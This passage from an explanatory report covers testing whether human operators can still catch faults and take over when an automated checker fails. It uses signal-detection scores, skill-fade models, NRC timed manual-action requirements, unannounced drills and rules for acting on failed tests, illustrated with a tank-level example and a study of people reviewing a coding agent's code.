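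The choice of faults can decide the result of a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. On two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An organisation that tested its reviewers with the easiest defects could pass people who would miss most of the others. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore choose the faults, preferably from records of real ones. Even then, the score applies only to the kinds of fault in the test.

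Asking operators how well they are doing cannot replace testing them. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Testing the system and repeating the test

The tester can use the same cases to measure what the system contributes. When two sources of evidence are independent, their combined squared d′ is the sum of their separate squared d′ values. In Gan and Gan's main illustration, staff who review software detect 50.0% of errors on their own and 91.1% with an automated checker, with 5% false alarms in both cases. Their d′ rises from 1.645 to 2.993 and its square from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25 to the squared value.

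The tester then scores the checker alone. If its squared d′ is also 6.25, the staff are using all of its evidence. If it is 9, some of that evidence is not improving their judgments, either because the checker's errors overlap with theirs or because they defer to it when they should not. The comparison requires a checker that rates how suspicious each case is, because one that reports only "pass" or "fail" discards information, and that loss can be mistaken for the same shortfall.

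Repeating the checker's test on fresh cases from current work can expose a silent failure. For example, if a team starts using a programming language that the checker handles badly, the checker still issues reports as usual, but its d′ falls.

The tester estimates retention by examining the same people again after a period in their normal job. The cases have to be new, or the operators may remember the answers. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) mentions a nuclear plant that reused too many examination questions. Inspectors and the plant had to compare scores to establish that the repetition had made no difference.

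In Gan and Gan's model, the part of a person's score that needs no special training does not fade. In their illustration, untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25, so 2.46 of the staff's 2.71 comes from training and practice. If 15% of that 2.46 disappears in one period without practice, the loss is 0.37, which is too small for a single test to detect because the standard error of the squared score is about 0.8. Testing five people after five periods without practice would work better, because their average loss would be 1.37, with a standard error of less than 0.5.

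Few employees go entirely without practice, so the organisation also has to record how much each person does. Otherwise it can't tell whether a stable score reflects lasting skill or continued practice. Luck also distorts the results, because someone who did well on the first test partly by chance will tend to do worse on the second, which looks like forgetting. Gan and Gan correct for this statistically by dividing each test into two halves and scoring them separately.

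### A reserve that lasts until help arrives

An operator who just meets the requirement on the day the system fails may not meet it for long. In the example described earlier, Gan and Gan assume that 10% of ability disappears each period and that new training takes four periods to take effect. Under these assumptions, staff who need an ability of 1 throughout must start at 1.372. Those who start at 1 fall to 0.729 before the training takes effect.

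The 37% reserve applies to "ability", defined here as squared d′ above the untrained level, not to the number of detections. If the requirement is to detect 90% of faults with 5% false alarms, staff who start at exactly that level will detect about 81% three periods later. Staff who start with the full reserve will detect about 96% at first and 90% after three periods.

Less reserve is needed if training is already under way. If trainees part-way through a course add 0.2 to the staff's ability one period into the failure, a starting level of 1.15 is enough. The reserve can also be smaller if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps people in practice, or if the system is certain to be restored sooner. Training that starts only after the system fails adds nothing during the first four periods.

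### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Gan and Gan simulated organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. Each organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the full harm from missed errors. After working for a long time, the checker fails.

| Checker | Detection while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
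|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The first and last rows show the trade-off described earlier, in which a better checker leaves staff with less skill to fall back on if it fails. The organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice and only a little training, because human skill prevents few additional errors while the checker works so well. At the moment of failure, that organisation's staff do little better than untrained people, who would detect 12.6% of errors.

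The organisation with the best checker has not made a mistake by its own standard. Over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the worst checker misses 15.0%. But during failures the first organisation misses 41.3% and the second misses 23.0%. An owner who has promised a minimum detection rate at all times can't rely on the long-run average. In the simulation, guaranteeing a detection rate of at least 50% would raise the first organisation's costs by about 15%.

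These results come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Skill fades by 15% a period, and the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods. The model assumes that staff know at once when the checker has failed, and that errors are equally common whether or not it works. In reality, the same software change could break the checker and introduce new errors. The result also depends on human skill adding information while the checker works. If people mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. Under very strict limits on false alarms, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other. The simulation therefore identifies an incentive that organisations should look out for, but it can't predict how much skill any of them will lose.

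### Time and teamwork

An operator who scores well on prepared cases may still respond too slowly in practice. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over an automated car. They also count the time needed to understand the situation as part of the handover. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their model leaves out response time, team coordination and awareness of the current situation.

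The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2016) lets a plant rely on a manual action in its safety analysis only if the time available exceeds the time required by an adequate margin. The plant breaks the action into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and estimates how long each will take. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible error. NRC staff examine the case more closely if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

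The operator compares the tank's tube with the screen every 15 minutes, so up to 15 minutes may pass before the first comparison. Suppose that walking to the tube takes 2 minutes, working out which instrument is wrong takes 8, and matching the settings and taking over takes 5, for a total of 30 minutes. The plausible error that adds the most time is missing the fault at one comparison and catching it at the next, which adds 15 minutes. This brings the total to 45 minutes, which matches the owner's claim, and the tank overflows after 60.

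People who did not make the estimates must then check them, and eventually the plant's crews carry out the action on a full simulator in real time. Every crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. The crews can be no larger than those in the analysis, and if the action needs extra people, the estimate includes the time to call them in. For work outside the control room, operators use the actual equipment or an accurate copy, and the test accounts for travel, lighting and communication.

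Testing whole crews matters because colleagues don't always correct one another. After the pipeline ruptured in Michigan, the supervisors agreed with the operators' wrong diagnosis. A tester could also have one crew member propose a plausible but wrong explanation and record whether anyone checks it against the readings.

Plants need a long-term programme for monitoring whether operators can still perform the action, but the NRC does not expect them to repeat the full simulator test periodically. That is reasonable given the cost of testing every crew, provided the monitoring includes timed attempts and not only attendance at training.

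### Surprise

An operator who knows that a test is under way expects faults. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly since the failure. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks differed between the two groups, although the difference in results remained after an adjustment for difficulty. If that difference is real, alertness after a failure wears off very quickly.

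Expecting faults also makes people readier to raise an alarm. The d′ score corrects for this readiness, but the detection rate at work still depends on it. An operator with a d′ of 2.93 who raises false alarms on 5% of sound readings detects 90% of faults. If months of normal readings make the same operator so reluctant that they raise false alarms on only 0.1%, they will detect about 43% of faults, even though their skill has not changed.

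Unannounced drills can show whether operators could still judge the situation and take over. During an ordinary shift, a supervisor freezes the level shown on the tank's screen while a colleague watches the real level, ready to close the valve. The operators know that drills happen but not when, and they treat every fault as real until the supervisor ends the drill. Drills should be fairly rare, since Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if its failures are often simulated.

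Rare drills can't measure the detection rate precisely. Operators would have to catch 29 faults in a row to show with 95% confidence that they detect at least 90% of them, which would take almost two and a half years at one drill a month. The results are most useful when compared with those of the announced test. Operators who catch 90% of faults in prepared cases but miss half the drills can diagnose the fault when they look for it. They probably need a different routine for checking the tube, and more lessons in diagnosis would not help much.

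### Whether the independent source still works

An operator can score perfectly on prepared readings even when the real glass tube is clogged. If the tube is blocked 8% of the time and the operator has no other information, a 90% detection rate in the test falls to 83% in practice. The NRC guards against this problem in its timed tests by requiring operators to use only the alarms, controls and displays that would still work during the event.

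A technician can test the tube by raising the tank's real level by a known amount and watching whether the water in the tube follows. Reading the tube at a steady level is not enough, because a tube that clogged at the setpoint would still show the setpoint. Afterwards, a second person should confirm that the valves connecting the tube to the tank are open, because the test at Buncefield could leave the safety switch disabled. The technician should also check whether the tube and the sensor have come to share anything since the last test. For example, if a digital gauge has replaced the tube and uses the sensor's power supply, it may pass every test and still fail at the same moment as the sensor.

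### Guidance for autonomous systems

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who work on such systems, has published safety objectives for autonomous systems, several of which concern people. A system must place reasonable demands on people, because a designer can't make it safe by asking them to do what they can't do. People must also have suitable interfaces, and users and maintainers must have appropriate training. The club suggests retraining operators after a set time or once the system has changed by a set amount, and warns against minimizing retraining to save money.

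The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still deliberately excludes staff competence, which the club considers a matter for each organisation. This division of responsibility is sensible, since a manufacturer can't control whom its customers employ. But it means a manufacturer could show that the operator's job is reasonable and the training good without anybody having tested whether the operators can do the job two years later.

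The two questions are also hard to separate. Finding 90% of stuck sensors may be a reasonable demand on someone who practised last month but not on someone who last practised two years ago. The club proposes using general data on human performance to help judge demands, but test scores from the actual operators would be better evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues address the operator's condition more directly, warning that it is often unrealistic to expect people who rarely take over to keep their skills as current as commercial pilots do. They also describe two hazards that a detection test would miss. An operator may override a system that is behaving safely, or it may be unclear whether the operator or the system is in control. Their guidance covers only work done before a system enters service, so an organisation that follows it has to plan later retests itself.

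### What a failed test should lead to

Testing operators improves safety only if the organisation acts when someone fails. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) directs inspectors at US nuclear plants to look at how the plant follows up a failed evaluation, for example by taking the operator off shift, retraining them and testing them again.

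High failure rates count against the whole training programme. The NRC treats a failure rate of 20% as more than a minor problem and carries out an additional inspection at 40%. At 50% or more, it may also inspect the quality of the training. The 20% and 40% thresholds are based on expert judgement, though the NRC considers that experience has supported them. Another organisation could start with similar figures and revise them as it collects results.

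For the tank, the owner might adopt these rules.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| An operator meets the requirement but has too little reserve | A refresher now, and an earlier retest |
| An operator fails on detection or time | No solo shifts until they have retrained and passed a test with new cases |
| A fifth or more of the operators fail, or a whole team misses a drill | Restricted operation, and a review of the training |
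| The glass tube fails its test | Restricted operation with measurements by hand, or a shutdown if nobody can take them |
| No qualified operator is available, or even restricted operation doesn't allow enough time | Shutdown until the owner fits an automatic cut-off or finds qualified staff |

Restricted operation has to make the operator's job easier. Lowering the setpoint to leave room for 1,800 litres instead of 1,200 gives the operator 90 minutes instead of 60. Accepting more false alarms also helps, because detecting 90% of faults requires a d′ of 2.93 at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 2.12 at 20%. The operator who scored 2.49 would fail the normal requirement but could detect about 95% of faults at the 20% rate. At one comparison every 15 minutes, the higher rate would mean about 19 false alarms a day instead of five, which a second person on shift might manage for a few weeks.

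The owner should set these rules before the first test, because a manager who is short of staff will later have a reason to accept a score just below the pass mark, such as 2.49. Strict consequences also give people a reason to make the test easy. US reactor operators must pass their tests to renew their licences, under rules published in the eCFR, and a plant that fails too many of them has fewer people to run it. The NRC can therefore run the examination itself if it loses confidence in a plant's own tests. A smaller organisation could exchange testers with another site.

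The owner loses some production by shutting down the tank. Other systems are harder to stop once they are running, so the organisation has to act on a failed test before the next run. An airline can take a pilot off the roster before a flight, and a hospital can postpone routine examinations until it has a doctor who has passed the test without the AI. If training can't get operators through the test in time, the NRC advises considering whether to automate the action.
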